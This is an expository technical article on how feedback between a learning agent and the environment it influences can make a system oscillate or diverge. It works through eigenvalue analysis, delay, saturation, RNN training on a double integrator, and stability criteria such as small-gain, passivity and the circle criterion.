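# Closed-loop instability in agents that learn from observations they influence

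## What is the loop between an agent and its observations?

A household thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off. The heater warms the room, so the thermostat's later measurements depend partly on its own switching. Engineers call this feedback. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, define it as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other, where a dynamical system is anything whose behaviour changes over time. Feedback kept steam engines at a constant speed and early aircraft level, but the same textbook warns that it can also cause "oscillations or even runaway behavior". The thermostat shows a mild form of this. Simple on-off control usually makes the temperature swing around the chosen value, because even a small error turns the heater fully on or off. Neither the room nor the thermostat would swing on its own, since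 a room heated at constant power settles at a steady temperature, and a thermostat that senses a constant temperature keeps its switch in one position.

A learning agent, such as a robot, a recommendation system or a trading program, acts on its surroundings, and its actions change the data it learns from next. The agent and its surroundings together can oscillate or diverge even when the agent's learning rule would settle on any fixed stream of data. Researchers have encountered this closed-loop instability in control theory, in reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) and in retraining prediction models on data that earlier versions helped to shape.

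### The loop as four equations

Let h be the agent state, meaning whatever the agent carries forward and updates from observations, and let x be the environment state. A prime marks the value at the next step.

- h′ = F(h, o): the agent updates its state from the observation o.
- a = p(h): the agent's policy p turns its state into an action a.
- x′ = f(x, a): the environment changes, partly because of the action.
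- o = g(x): the agent observes some function of the environment's state.

For a thermostat, x is the room's temperature, o the sensor reading, h the position of the switch and a the heater's power. A typical F turns the switch on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) sets up sequential decisions in nearly the same way, but adds random disturbances and lets the policy use the whole history of observations, which h summarises here.

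Substituting the second and fourth equations into the others gives h′ = F(h, g(x)) and x′ = f(x, p(h)). This pair is the composed system, which treats the agent and environment as one dynamical system. It describes the closed loop, in which the agent's actions affect its later observations. In the open loop, the observations are fixed in advance, and only h′ = F(h, o) remains. Engineers also use "open loop" for a controller that ignores measurements, such as a heater on a timer. The agent or the environment is stable on its own if it settles down when its input is fixed in advance.

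### Stability, gain and the ways a loop can fail

An equilibrium is a state that the rules leave unchanged. A pendulum on a rigid rod has one equilibrium hanging down and another balanced upright. An equilibrium is stable if the system stays near it after any small enough push, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. With friction, the hanging pendulum returns after a small push, while the upright one falls. Feedback can make an unstable equilibrium stable or a stable one unstable. Åström and Murray recount that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was unstable and stayed in the air because the pilot kept adjusting the rudder.

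In a linear system, the next state is a fixed matrix times the present one, and the matrix's eigenvalues determine whether disturbances shrink or grow. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a state along one of its characteristic directions. A disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks to about a third of its size in ten steps. With 1.1 it grows 2.6-fold, and with −1.1 it grows just as much but changes sign at every step. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce oscillations. The system returns to equilibrium from every starting state exactly when all its eigenvalues have absolute values below 1, meaning they lie inside the unit circle of the complex plane. In continuous time, their real parts must be negative instead. A smooth nonlinear system whose linear approximation has all its eigenvalues inside the circle also returns from small disturbances,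 but not necessarily from large ones.

A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify the size of its input signal. For example, a memory that updates by h′ = 0.5h + 0.5o, averaging its old value with the new observation, has a gain of 1, because a long steady signal comes through at nearly full size and no signal comes out larger. The loop gain is the factor by which one trip around a loop multiplies a disturbance. If a loudspeaker returns a sound to the microphone louder than before, the loop gain is above 1 and the system howls. The small-gain theorem guarantees that a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

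If two copies of the small memory start from different values and receive the same observations, the difference between them halves at every step, whatever the observations are. This property is called contraction, which means that trajectories with the same input approach each other exponentially from any starting points. Contraction requires more than boundedness. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a standard recurrent neural network, which feeds its own internal state back into itself, can keep that state within fixed limits and still behave chaotically. Whether the distance shrinks at every step also depends on how distance is measured. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives a system whose matrix can stretch ordinary distances by a factor of 1.44 in one step, but which contracts when the distance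 measure gives the second coordinate ten times the weight of the first.

Input-to-state stability concerns the size of the state rather than the gap between two trajectories. It requires that the effect of the starting state fade and that the size of the input bound what remains. After t steps, the small memory is no larger than 0.5^t times its starting size plus the largest observation so far. A running total, h′ = h + o, is not input-to-state stable because a constant observation of 1 makes it grow without limit. A chain of input-to-state stable systems, each feeding the next, is also input-to-state stable, but feeding the last system's output back into the first can make the whole system lose this property.

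An unstable loop may enter a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation of bounded size that the system produces by itself. The thermostat does this when it keeps a room moving between roughly 19 and 21 degrees. The loop may instead show runaway, which is growth in one direction until something saturates or breaks. Runaway can be abrupt. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, dx/dt = x², becomes infinite at time 1.

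### Three things that can be the agent state

The most familiar agent state is a memory updated at every step. Two examples are the internal state of a recurrent network and the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a vehicle's position from noisy readings. Hardt and Recht describe the filter as simulating the system's known dynamics and correcting the simulation in proportion to its latest prediction error. A memory is stable on its own if it forgets where it started, so that two copies receiving the same observations converge to the same state. Common designs do not ensure this. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) notes that two copies of a standard gated recurrent unit, a widely used recurrent network, may never converge under the same inputs, and it presents a variant that contracts for every possible state and input.

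Such guarantees hold for shared inputs. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) analyses networks with contractive updates and shows that a small change in their weights moves the memory's trajectory only slightly when both versions receive the same inputs. If each version used its memory to choose actions, the two would soon receive different observations, and the bound would no longer apply.

The agent state can also include parameters adjusted during operation. A heating controller might estimate how strongly its heater warms the house, revise the estimate as readings arrive, and use it to set the heater's power. The values a reinforcement learner assigns to its possible actions are also parameters of this kind. Parameters are stable on their own if the estimates settle when the stream of data is fixed. Suppose a controller estimates a number θ from readings y = θu, where u is a known heater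 setting, and changes its estimate by αu times the prediction error, where α is the step size. Each reading then multiplies the estimation error by 1 − αu². If u is constant, the error dies out when αu² is between 0 and 2. In the closed loop, the controller uses its estimate to choose u, so this factor changes with the estimate.

On the slowest scale, the agent state is a whole model refitted between deployments. In one step of the loop, which may take weeks, an operator deploys the model, collects data while people respond to it, and fits a new version. For example, drivers who follow a navigation service's advice change the traffic that its next travel-time model learns from. On this scale, the agent is stable on its own if refitting on an unchanging source of data yields an unchanging model. An operator who refits from scratch on ample data easily meets this condition. The new model depends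 only on the data, so F(h, o) does not involve h and the agent settles in one round. Any oscillation over successive rounds must then come through the data.

Learning can fail even when the agent does not influence its observations. Gradient descent, which improves a model through repeated corrections, diverges on a fixed data set if the corrections are too large. In the heating example, this happens when αu² exceeds 2. Some value-learning methods also diverge on a fixed stream of experience gathered by a different policy, which is called off-policy divergence. In these cases the agent's update is itself unstable, so changing how the environment responds would not fix it.

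### Why recorded data cannot reveal an unstable loop

Developers often test an agent by replaying a log. They feed it recorded observations and score its proposed actions against the recorded actions or some other fixed standard. The next observation is the same whatever the agent proposes. The test never uses the environment's rule f, so an agent gets the same score whether the real environment would damp its mistakes or amplify them.

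Near an equilibrium, the linear approximation of the combined system is a matrix with four blocks: the effect of the agent's state on itself, of the environment on the agent, of the agent on the environment, and of the environment on itself. If the agent had no effect on the environment, the system's eigenvalues would be those of the agent and the environment taken separately, and testing each part alone would be enough to determine stability near the equilibrium. Replaying recorded observations sets the agent's effect on the environment to zero, so it leaves out any change that effect makes to the eigenvalues.

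Even perfect performance on recorded data may not determine whether the closed loop is stable. *The internal model principle in reservoir computing* (Saqib and Padoan, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A reservoir is a fixed dynamical system that turns an input signal into several internal signals. Training adjusts only the weights in a weighted sum of these signals, called the readout, so that it reproduces the input. For prediction, the user disconnects the input signal and feeds the readout back instead, so the reservoir's own output replaces the environment as the source of its input. The example has three internal variables that decay at rates 1, 2 and 3 when there is no input, so the reservoir is stable on its own. Infinitely many readouts reproduce the training signal, a sine wave, with zero error, and they differ only in one number, κ.

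Once the loop is closed, two eigenvalues regenerate the sine wave and the third equals −42/17 + κ/√51. Because the system runs in continuous time, it is unstable when the third eigenvalue is positive, which happens when κ exceeds about 17.6. If the reservoir has already locked on to the wave when recording begins, the training error is the same for every κ, so the data contain no information about κ. With the third eigenvalue at 0.3, a disturbance of 0.05 along the unstable direction grows twentyfold in ten time units, even though the readout fits the record perfectly.

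When the recording includes the start-up phase, that phase determines κ more or less by accident. Saqib and Padoan obtained an unstable predictor for every recording length they plotted when the reservoir started empty, but a stable one for recordings of 8 time units or more when it started from another state. The example is tiny and linear, but the cause is general, because stability depends on what happens just beside the states the system visited, and a log covers only the visited states. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025), a review of a common type of reservoir, also warns that a network that forgets its starting state under a given input may still be unstable when it runs on its own output.

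Driving software that scores well on recorded drives can score poorly when traffic reacts to it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for methods tested both on recorded drives and in Bench2Drive, a simulator with reactive traffic. Among seven methods, the distance between planned and recorded paths did not predict the simulator's driving score, and UniAD, the method with the smallest error, came second to last. A newer score that checks for collisions and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator score across eight methods, though it still replays recorded traffic. One very cautious system ranked third on recorded data but fifth in the simulator, which penalises slow driving. These scores measure driving quality, and a poor one need not mean an unstable loop. They do show the effect of a structural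 difference between the tests that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists. Replay tests a policy in situations that an expert driver reached, while closed-loop testing uses situations that the policy itself brought about. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) observes that replay also assumes fixed human goals, whereas a person working with a robot adapts to it.

An open-loop measurement can still be useful if closed-loop runs have established how to interpret it. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) measured how strongly errors in a position reading disturbed robot policies in open loop. Among 16 policies of one type on one task, closed-loop success fell steeply as this sensitivity fell, and the least sensitive policy, which looked the most robust in open loop, was the most fragile in operation. The rank correlation was 0.93, high enough to predict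 a new policy's success without running it, but the prediction required a calibration curve obtained by running other policies in closed loop.

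## How can two stable parts form an unstable whole?

Two equations, one for the agent and one for the environment, are enough to show the effect:

- h′ = 0.5h + bx
- x′ = 0.5x + kh

Let x be the error in a room's temperature and h a controller's fading memory of that error. The controller is the agent and the room is its environment. b measures how strongly the controller responds to its observations, and k measures how strongly the room responds to the controller. When b and k are both zero, x and h each halve at every step. With a constant input, each settles at a constant value. Both parts are therefore stable on their own.

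When the loop is closed, a disturbance that multiplies both variables by the same factor λ at each step must satisfy (λ − 0.5)h = bx and (λ − 0.5)x = kh. Multiplying the two equations and cancelling hx gives (λ − 0.5)² = kb, so the eigenvalues of the composed system are 0.5 ± √(kb). Stability therefore depends on b and k only through their product, so swapping the agent's sensitivity with the environment's leaves it unchanged.

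The table follows x after a disturbance sets it to 1 while h is still 0.

| Step | kb = 0.16 | kb = 0.36 | kb = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.61 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.67 | −1.38 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.73 | −0.44 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 3.36 | −9.21 |

All three columns agree at step 1 because the agent's response has not yet affected the environment. With kb = 0.16, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. The disturbance dies out, but it soon shrinks by only a tenth per step, whereas in either part alone it would shrink by half. With kb = 0.36, the larger eigenvalue is 1.1, so the system is unstable. x passes its starting value by step 8 and reaches 59 by step 50. With kb = −1, the agent acts against the error, as a controller should, but its corrections overshoot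 by more each time. The eigenvalues are 0.5 ± i, with absolute value √1.25, or about 1.12, so the oscillation grows by about 12 per cent per step.

When the feedback is positive, meaning that the agent's response reinforces the error, the larger eigenvalue reaches 1 at kb = 0.25. When it is negative, the eigenvalues have absolute value √(0.25 + |kb|), which reaches 1 at |kb| = 0.75. If x stayed at 1, h would settle at 2b, and holding h there would make x settle at 4kb. A steady disturbance is therefore multiplied by 4kb each time around the loop. This factor is 1 at the positive-feedback limit, 0.64 in the first column and 1.44 in the second. The small-gain theorem uses only the sizes of signals, so it guarantees stability for |kb| below 0.25 whatever the sign of the feedback. For negative feedback, that is a third of the actual limit.

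When the parts decay more slowly, much less coupling is enough to make the whole unstable. If both variables keep a fraction ρ of their value at each step instead of 0.5, the limits become (1 − ρ)² for positive feedback and 1 − ρ² for negative feedback. At ρ = 0.9, they are only 0.01 and 0.19.

Even a stable loop can magnify persistent errors. If something adds a constant amount d to x at every step, x settles at 2d without the coupling, at 5.6d when kb = 0.16, and at 0.59d when kb = −0.6. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, derives the general form of this effect for a neural network trained offline and then placed in a control loop. A small error in the network's weights shifts the states the system visits by roughly (I − Φ)⁻¹Λ times the error, where I is the identity matrix, Φ is the matrix of the linearised closed loop, and Λ measures how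 the weights affect the next state. The shift stays bounded if all of Φ's eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, and Lippi relies on a conventional controller running alongside the network to keep them there.

### Why delay turns correction into amplification

Suppose that the agent's influence takes one extra step to reach the environment, so that x′ depends on the previous value of h. The equation for the eigenvalues becomes λ(λ − 0.5)² = kb. For negative feedback of strength m, so that kb = −m, this expands to

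λ³ − λ² + 0.25λ + m = 0.

With m = 0 the roots are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. As m increases, two of them become a complex pair and move outwards. At the limit of stability these two lie on the unit circle, so their product is 1. The product of all three roots is −m, so the third root is −m. The three roots add up to 1, so the pair adds up to 1 + m. The products of the roots taken two at a time add up to 0.25, so 1 − m(1 + m) = 0.25, or m² + m = 0.75. The positive solution is m = 0.5.

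One step of delay lowers the limit for negative feedback from 0.75 to 0.5. In a loop with kb = −0.6, a disturbance shrinks by 8 per cent per step without the delay and grows by 5 per cent per step with it. Two steps of delay lower the limit to 0.41, five to 0.31 and ten to 0.28. The limit approaches 0.25 but never falls below it, because with d steps of delay the equation is λᵈ(λ − 0.5)² = kb, and the left side has absolute value at least 0.25 whenever λ lies on or outside the unit circle. For positive feedback the limit is 0.25 at every delay, because delayed feedback still reinforces the disturbance, though more slowly.

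Åström and Murray trace a sine wave around the loop to find where an oscillation can sustain itself. The oscillation persists if the wave comes back with the same size and timing. Negative feedback inverts the wave, so it normally comes back opposing the original. But if the loop also delays the wave by half a period, the inverted wave lines up with the original, and each correction pushes the swing further.

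In the example without extra delay, this happens to a wave with a period of six steps. Each variable lags a quarter of a period behind its input, so the two lags add up to half a period. One trip around the loop multiplies the wave's size by |kb|/0.75. An extra step of delay supplies some of the lag, so the alignment now occurs for a slower wave, with a period of about 8.7 steps. Because both parts average over recent inputs, they weaken slow waves less than fast ones, and the multiplier rises to |kb|/0.5. With a very long delay, the critical wave is so slow that it is almost constant, and the multiplier approaches 4|kb|, its value for a steady signal. The multiplier rises because the delay shifts reinforcement to waves that the rest of the loop passes on more strongly, not because the delay itself amplifies them.

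The same idea appeared in physics in 1830, when the astronomer George Airy tried to explain how a steady stream of air keeps the vocal cords vibrating. Jenkins (2011) recounts in *Self-oscillation* that Airy supposed the air needs time to adjust, so the force on a cord depends on where the cord was a moment earlier. For a short delay τ, a restoring force −Kx(t − τ) is approximately −Kx(t) + Kτv(t), where v is the velocity. The added term points in the direction of motion, so it adds energy to the vibration instead of removing it as friction would. Physicists call this negative damping. Jenkins also classifies the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows bridge and the swaying of London's Millennium Footbridge in 2000 as self-oscillations, in which the motion controls the timing of the force that drives it.

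Delay also limits how far a feedback scheme can scale. Computers send data over the internet more slowly when routers drop their packets, but they detect each drop only after a delay. Åström and Murray analyse a model of this loop in which raising the link's capacity while the delay stays fixed eventually makes the traffic unstable, because the gain around the loop grows with capacity.

Weakening the coupling stabilizes the two-variable example and most practical loops, but Åström and Murray give an exception. Their loop contains an integrator, which keeps a running total, and is stable at its original gain. Dividing that gain by any number between 4.5 and 12 makes the loop unstable, and dividing it by more than 12 makes it stable again. Engineers first saw this behaviour in feedback amplifiers, and Harry Nyquist developed the theory behind the sine-wave test partly to explain it.

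### How saturation produces a limit cycle

In a linear model an unstable oscillation grows forever, but a physical limit, such as a heater's maximum power, can hold it at a fixed size. In the example with b = 1 and k = −1, we can cap the agent's influence so that any h above 1 affects the environment as 1 would, and any h below −1 as −1 would. Small disturbances do not reach the cap and still grow by 12 per cent per step. Eventually the system settles into a six-step cycle in which h takes the values 0, 4/3, 4/3, 0, −4/3, −4/3 and x takes the values 4/3, 2/3, −2/3, −4/3, −2/3, 2/3.

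The stability limit determines the size of the cycle. At its peaks h is 4/3 but only 1 reaches the environment, so the cap reduces the agent's influence to three quarters of its uncapped strength. The effective value of kb is then −0.75, where oscillations neither grow nor shrink. The cap removes a larger fraction of the agent's influence when swings are larger, so swings above this size shrink and those below it grow. A run that starts with x at 10 comes close to the same cycle within about twenty steps.

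Engineers extend this reasoning to other loops with an approximation called the describing function. It replaces the capped element with an equivalent gain N that depends on the amplitude A of the incoming sine wave. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems with Nonlinear Functions* (2010), a cap at ±T has

N(A) = (2/π)[arcsin(T/A) + (T/A)√(1 − (T/A)²)]

when A exceeds T, and N = 1 otherwise. The gain falls as the amplitude rises, because the output cannot grow any further. A limit cycle appears at the amplitude where N brings the loop exactly to its stability limit. The method treats the signal as a pure sine wave, so it works best when the rest of the loop filters out the sharp corners that the cap creates.

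The lecture tests the method on a simulated third-order system with a cap of 1. The method predicts a cycle of amplitude 2.21 at a gain setting of 1.5, an amplitude of 1.38 at a setting of 1, and no cycle at 0.7, and the simulations agree well. If an on-off switch replaces the cap, the system still cycles at 0.7, with an amplitude of about 1.07. The switch's equivalent gain, 4T/(πA), becomes very large for small signals, so lowering the setting shrinks the cycle but does not remove it. For the same reason, a weaker heater would not stop a thermostat's swings.

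With positive feedback, the same cap stops the runaway growth, but h never returns to 0. At kb = 0.36 with b = 1, it settles at 1.44 or −1.44, depending on the direction of the first disturbance. In both cases, the cap keeps the variables bounded only because the environment is stable on its own. If x grew without any input, a cap on the agent would also limit its ability to bring x back.

A limit cycle is not always a fault. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes recurrent networks trained to navigate mazes and play simple video games, keeping their memory from one attempt at a task to the next. Once a network had worked out its task, its memory and the environment together settled into a repeating loop, and they returned to it after the researchers disturbed either one. Nearby trajectories of the trained systems converged,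 whereas those of randomly initialised networks moved apart. The cycle has a different source from the one in the capped example. Li and colleagues attribute it to the environment's reset after each attempt, which acts repeatedly on contracting memory dynamics.

### A network that learns to steer a mass

In the examples so far, b and k were fixed. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, tracked the eigenvalues of the composed system as training changed the agent. Their environment is a mass that moves along a line without friction. At each step, its position increases by its velocity, and its velocity increases by the force the agent applies. The agent must bring the mass to rest at a target but observes only its position.

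This environment, called a double integrator, is not asymptotically stable. Both its eigenvalues equal 1, and after even a slight push the mass drifts at constant speed. The experiment is therefore not strictly a case of two stable parts, but it shows how an agent whose own memory fades almost at once can turn a steady drift into exponential growth.

The agent is a recurrent network of 100 neurons. At each step, its state h becomes h′ = tanh(Wh + my), where y is the newly observed position, W holds the weights between neurons and m holds the input weights. It applies a force z·h, where z holds the output weights. Ger and Barak started W with random entries so small that its eigenvalues have absolute values of about 0.1 or less. They ran episodes of 50 steps from random starting positions and velocities. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to reduce the average squared distance from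 the resting state at the target.

For the analysis they replaced the tanh function with a straight line. The mass and the network then form one linear system with 102 variables and the matrix

P = [ A, Bzᵀ ; mCA, W ],

where the semicolon separates the upper row of blocks from the lower. A describes the free motion of the mass, B applies the force to its velocity, and C picks out the position. Bzᵀ carries the network's output to the mass, and mCA carries the new position back to the network.

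#### Stage 1: pulling towards the target

Early in training, W has little effect, and the force is σ times the position, where σ = z·m is the overlap between the output and input weights. The position and velocity then follow the equations of the two-variable example with ρ = 1 instead of 0.5, and the eigenvalues are 1 ± √σ. Both stability limits are now zero. If the overlap is positive, the force pushes the mass away from the target, and one eigenvalue exceeds 1. If it is negative, the force pulls the mass back, but the eigenvalues are a complex pair with absolute value √(1 + |σ|), which also exceeds 1, so the mass overshoots the target by more each time. The composed system is therefore unstable for every nonzero overlap, even though the network's own recurrence is close to zero.

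The swings grow because the force lags behind the position, as in Airy's negative damping. A force proportional to position acts like a spring, and a frictionless spring would keep the mass oscillating at constant size. Here the force at each step depends on the position before the mass moves. This one-step delay causes all of the growth. If the force depended on the position after the move, the eigenvalues for small negative overlaps would lie exactly on the unit circle.

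Training nevertheless led to a small negative overlap from every initial value that Ger and Barak tried. The length of the episode explains why. With σ = −0.1, a disturbance grows about elevenfold in 50 steps, while with σ = 0.1 it grows roughly 900,000-fold, so the loss rises far more steeply for positive σ. Pulling the mass back also reduces the error early in the episode, and the worst of the later growth comes after step 50, which the loss doesn't include. In their theory, the preferred overlap tends to zero as episodes become longer. The loss falls quickly throughout this stage, while gradient descent settles on an unstable loop.

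#### Stage 2: building a memory of velocity

To stop the swings, the agent must also resist the velocity. With a force of −k₁ times the position minus k₂ times the velocity, the loop is stable exactly when 0 < k₁ < k₂ < 2 + k₁/2. The resistance to motion must be stronger than the pull towards the target, so no rule that uses only the current position can work. The network has to estimate velocity from earlier positions, which requires useful connections in W.

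A short memory can be enough to stabilize the loop. A force of −0.4 times the current position gives eigenvalues of absolute value 1.18. Adding 0.3 times the previous position reduces the largest absolute value to 0.88, because the combined force is equivalent to a pull of −0.1 times the current position plus a resistance of 0.3 times the latest movement. Ger and Barak describe this effect with a cubic equation. When W has the simple form uvᵀ, which training tends to produce, four overlaps among the vectors z, m, u and v determine all the eigenvalues that matter.

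While the network acquires this memory, the training loss plateaus. Ger and Barak attribute the plateau to a conflict between two goals. Making the output weights more negative reduces the error at the start of an episode but speeds up the divergence towards its end. Successive updates alternate between the two goals, and the leading eigenvalues zigzag towards the unit circle. Ger and Barak tested this explanation by training copies of one network with different episode lengths. As predicted, the leading eigenvalue moved away from the stable region with short episodes and towards it with long ones. Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients, removed the zigzag in this task and usually shortened the plateau, so both depend partly on the training method.

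The plateau ends when the leading eigenvalues enter the unit circle. At that point the mass still swings many times before it comes to rest. The researchers checked this result in the full tanh network by fitting its behaviour with values of k₁ and k₂. The plateau ended when the fitted values crossed from the unstable region to the stable one.

#### Stage 3: refining a stable loop

Once the loop is stable, the loss drops again and the mass moves to the target quickly and without oscillating. The leading pair of eigenvalues moves further inside the circle, while a third, real eigenvalue grows large enough to affect the motion. Early and late errors still conflict, so an update that improves one part of the episode often worsens the other.

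Penalising large forces changed the final behaviour but left the three stages intact, as did modelling the network and mass in continuous time. The theory covers only a linear environment and gradients that the researchers computed directly through it. They did not test sparse rewards or the noisier gradient estimates common in reinforcement learning.

### The same network trained in open loop

Ger and Barak also trained an identical network, with the same initial weights, without letting it act. They fed random noise to a teacher network that had already learned the task, recorded its outputs, and trained the student to reproduce them. During this training they periodically connected the student to the mass to measure its closed-loop loss, but the student did not learn from these tests.

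At first, both the student and the network that had learned by acting improved in the closed loop. Then the student became strongly unstable, and its closed-loop loss rose to a sharp peak while its training loss continued to fall. The closed-loop loss later recovered, although the training loss improved only slightly further, and the student finished close to the other network. Over the whole run, the training loss fell by about one order of magnitude and the closed-loop loss by about four orders.

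With the two-position rule, a student can reduce its imitation error and still make the loop less stable. Suppose the teacher applies −0.4 times the current position plus 0.3 times the previous one, and the training inputs are independent noise of variance 1. A student that outputs nothing has a mean squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. If it first learns the response to the current position, the error falls to 0.09. In the closed loop, the student that outputs nothing lets the mass drift at constant speed, but the half-trained student makes it swing with an amplitude that grows by 18 per cent per step, or about 4,500-fold over an episode. Learning the other term removes the remaining error and makes the loop stable.

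Ger and Barak suggest a similar cause for the peak in their experiment. Open-loop training does not penalise long-term divergence, so the output weights can grow before the network has a usable memory of velocity. In closed-loop training, the consequences of the network's actions limit the growth of those weights until it has that memory.

The peak also appeared in a harder task, in which a network steered a cursor along a two-dimensional path made of several sine waves. Networks that trained in the closed loop learned to follow the slow waves first and the faster ones later, and the loss dropped each time. Students trained on random noise became unstable or ineffective. Imitation succeeded only when the student's inputs came from a cursor that the teacher controlled, and even then the closed-loop loss peaked before it fell.

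## Which conditions keep the composed system stable when the agent's rules are fixed?

Many agents stop updating their weights once they begin to operate, and only their memory changes. A designer can therefore try to prove that the loop is stable before switching it on. The available stability conditions differ in what the designer must know about the environment, and those that require less knowledge limit the agent to weaker responses.

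### The small-gain theorem

The simplest condition comes from the small-gain theorem and uses only the gain of each part of the loop. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966) proves the theorem without assuming that the parts are linear or constant over time, so that the stability of a closed loop can be judged from open-loop measurements.

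Write ‖x‖ for the size of the signal x over the first T steps, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. If the agent has gain γ₁ and the environment has gain γ₂, then

‖h‖ ≤ γ₁‖x‖ + c₁ and ‖x‖ ≤ γ₂‖h‖ + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ account for the starting states and any finite outside disturbance. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives ‖x‖ ≤ γ₁γ₂‖x‖ + γ₂c₁ + c₂. If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, this rearranges to

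‖x‖ ≤ (γ₂c₁ + c₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so the sum of squares stays finite however long the loop runs. Both x and h therefore converge to zero.

In the two-variable example, the gains are 2|b| and 2|k|, so the limit on |kb| is 0.25. With kb = 0.16 and a starting disturbance of 1 in x, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.2 on ‖x‖, and the actual value is 1.46.

This limit is exact for positive feedback and stricter than necessary for negative feedback. It holds at any delay because a delay shifts a signal in time without enlarging it, so its gain is 1. The true limit for negative feedback falls towards 0.25 as the delay grows, so a designer who does not know the delay cannot safely exceed 0.25.

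For nonlinear parts, the gain can depend on the size of the signal. Suppose that whenever |x| eventually stays below s, |h| eventually stays below γ₁(s), and that the environment's gain γ₂ bounds |x| in terms of |h| in the same way. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) gives the small-gain theorem for such input-to-state stable parts. The loop is stable if γ₂(γ₁(s)) < s for every positive s, because each trip around the loop then lowers the eventual bound on |x|.

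The inequality is still useful if it holds only for some sizes. In the capped example with b = 1 and k = −1, the environment never receives more than 1 from the agent, so |x| eventually stays below any level above 2, however large it was at the start. The limit cycle found earlier is consistent with this, since it peaks at 4/3. The inequality holds only for small sizes if the agent responds to the square of its observation, h′ = 0.5h + x², with k = 0.1. Then γ₂(γ₁(s)) = 0.4s², which is below s only when s is below 2.5. The point x = 2.5, h = 12.5 is an unstable equilibrium. The variables decay to zero if both start positive and below these values, and grow without bound if both start above them.

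A language-model agent with fixed weights can have a similar threshold if it writes to a memory that it later reads. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one bad entry can affect many later steps. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a loop in which a lenient grader lets wrong answers into the memory, where they cause more wrong answers. Let p be the share of wrong entries and e₀ + κp the agent's error rate, where κ measures how strongly the memory affects new answers. If the grader accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, p settles at e₀/(1 − κ). A base error rate of 10 per cent then becomes 20 per cent when κ is 0.5. In the general model, the low-error equilibrium is stable when a small increase in p shrinks after one pass through the loop. Beyond a critical κ, the memory drifts towards containing only wrong entries. On BIRD, a benchmark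 of database questions, the predicted share of wrong entries matched the share observed in the memory.

### Passivity and the circle criterion

The small-gain theorem doesn't account for whether a returning signal reinforces or opposes the original, so it can fail to guarantee stability for many loops that are stable. *Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (Megretski, 2004) illustrates this with the linear system s/(s² + s + 1), which has a gain of 1. This system describes, for example, how the velocity of a mass on a spring with friction responds to a force. If a controller applies a force of −K times the velocity, the theorem guarantees stability only for K below 1, but the loop is stable for every positive K because the controller adds friction.

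Passivity applies to this kind of case. A part that starts at rest is passive if the running sum of its input times its output never falls below zero. When the input is a force and the output a velocity, the product is power, so a passive part never releases more energy than it has received. Zames's third theorem covers negative feedback between two passive parts when one of them has finite gain γ and also meets a stricter condition. For that part, the running sum of input times output must be at least δ times the running sum of squared inputs, for some positive δ.

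Let u be the input of this stricter part, y its output, z the other part's response to y, and e an outside signal, so that u = e − z. Then Σey = Σuy + Σzy. The last sum is not negative because the other part is passive, and Σuy is at least δ‖u‖². Since Σey cannot exceed ‖e‖‖y‖, which is at most γ‖e‖‖u‖, it follows that

‖u‖ ≤ (γ/δ)‖e‖.

The gain of the other part does not appear, so it can be as large as one likes.

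A continuous-time version of the two-variable example, dh/dt = −h + bx and dx/dt = −x + kh, has eigenvalues −1 ± √(kb). With negative feedback (kb < 0), their real part is −1, so the system is stable however strong the feedback is. The step-by-step version is not stable at every strength, because each part responds one step late. If a part's input alternates between 1 and −1, its output settles into the opposite alternation. The sum of the products of input and output then becomes negative, so the part is not passive. An agent that acts at fixed intervals therefore cannot rely on the continuous-time result when the feedback is strong.

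The circle criterion allows for such lags. It applies to a loop with one linear part and one element whose output always lies between two fixed multiples of its input. The criterion is named for a circle that the linear part's frequency response must avoid. Zames (1966, Part II) studied loops of this form and linked the condition to the gain and phase shift that engineers use for linear systems.

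In the capped example, the element is the cap, and its output lies between 0 and 1 times its input. For these two multiples the circle becomes a half-plane. The linear part of the loop multiplies a wave that advances by an angle θ per step by

G(θ) = |kb|/(e^{iθ} − 0.5)²,

and with negative feedback the criterion requires the real part of G to stay above −1. The smallest real part is −14|kb|/9, for a wave with a period of about 7.7 steps. The criterion therefore guarantees stability for |kb| below 9/14, or about 0.64. This is lower than 0.75 because the criterion covers every element between the two multiples, including an agent whose influence varies from step to step. Unlike the small-gain theorem it depends on timing, so an extra step of delay would lower the figure to below 0.5.

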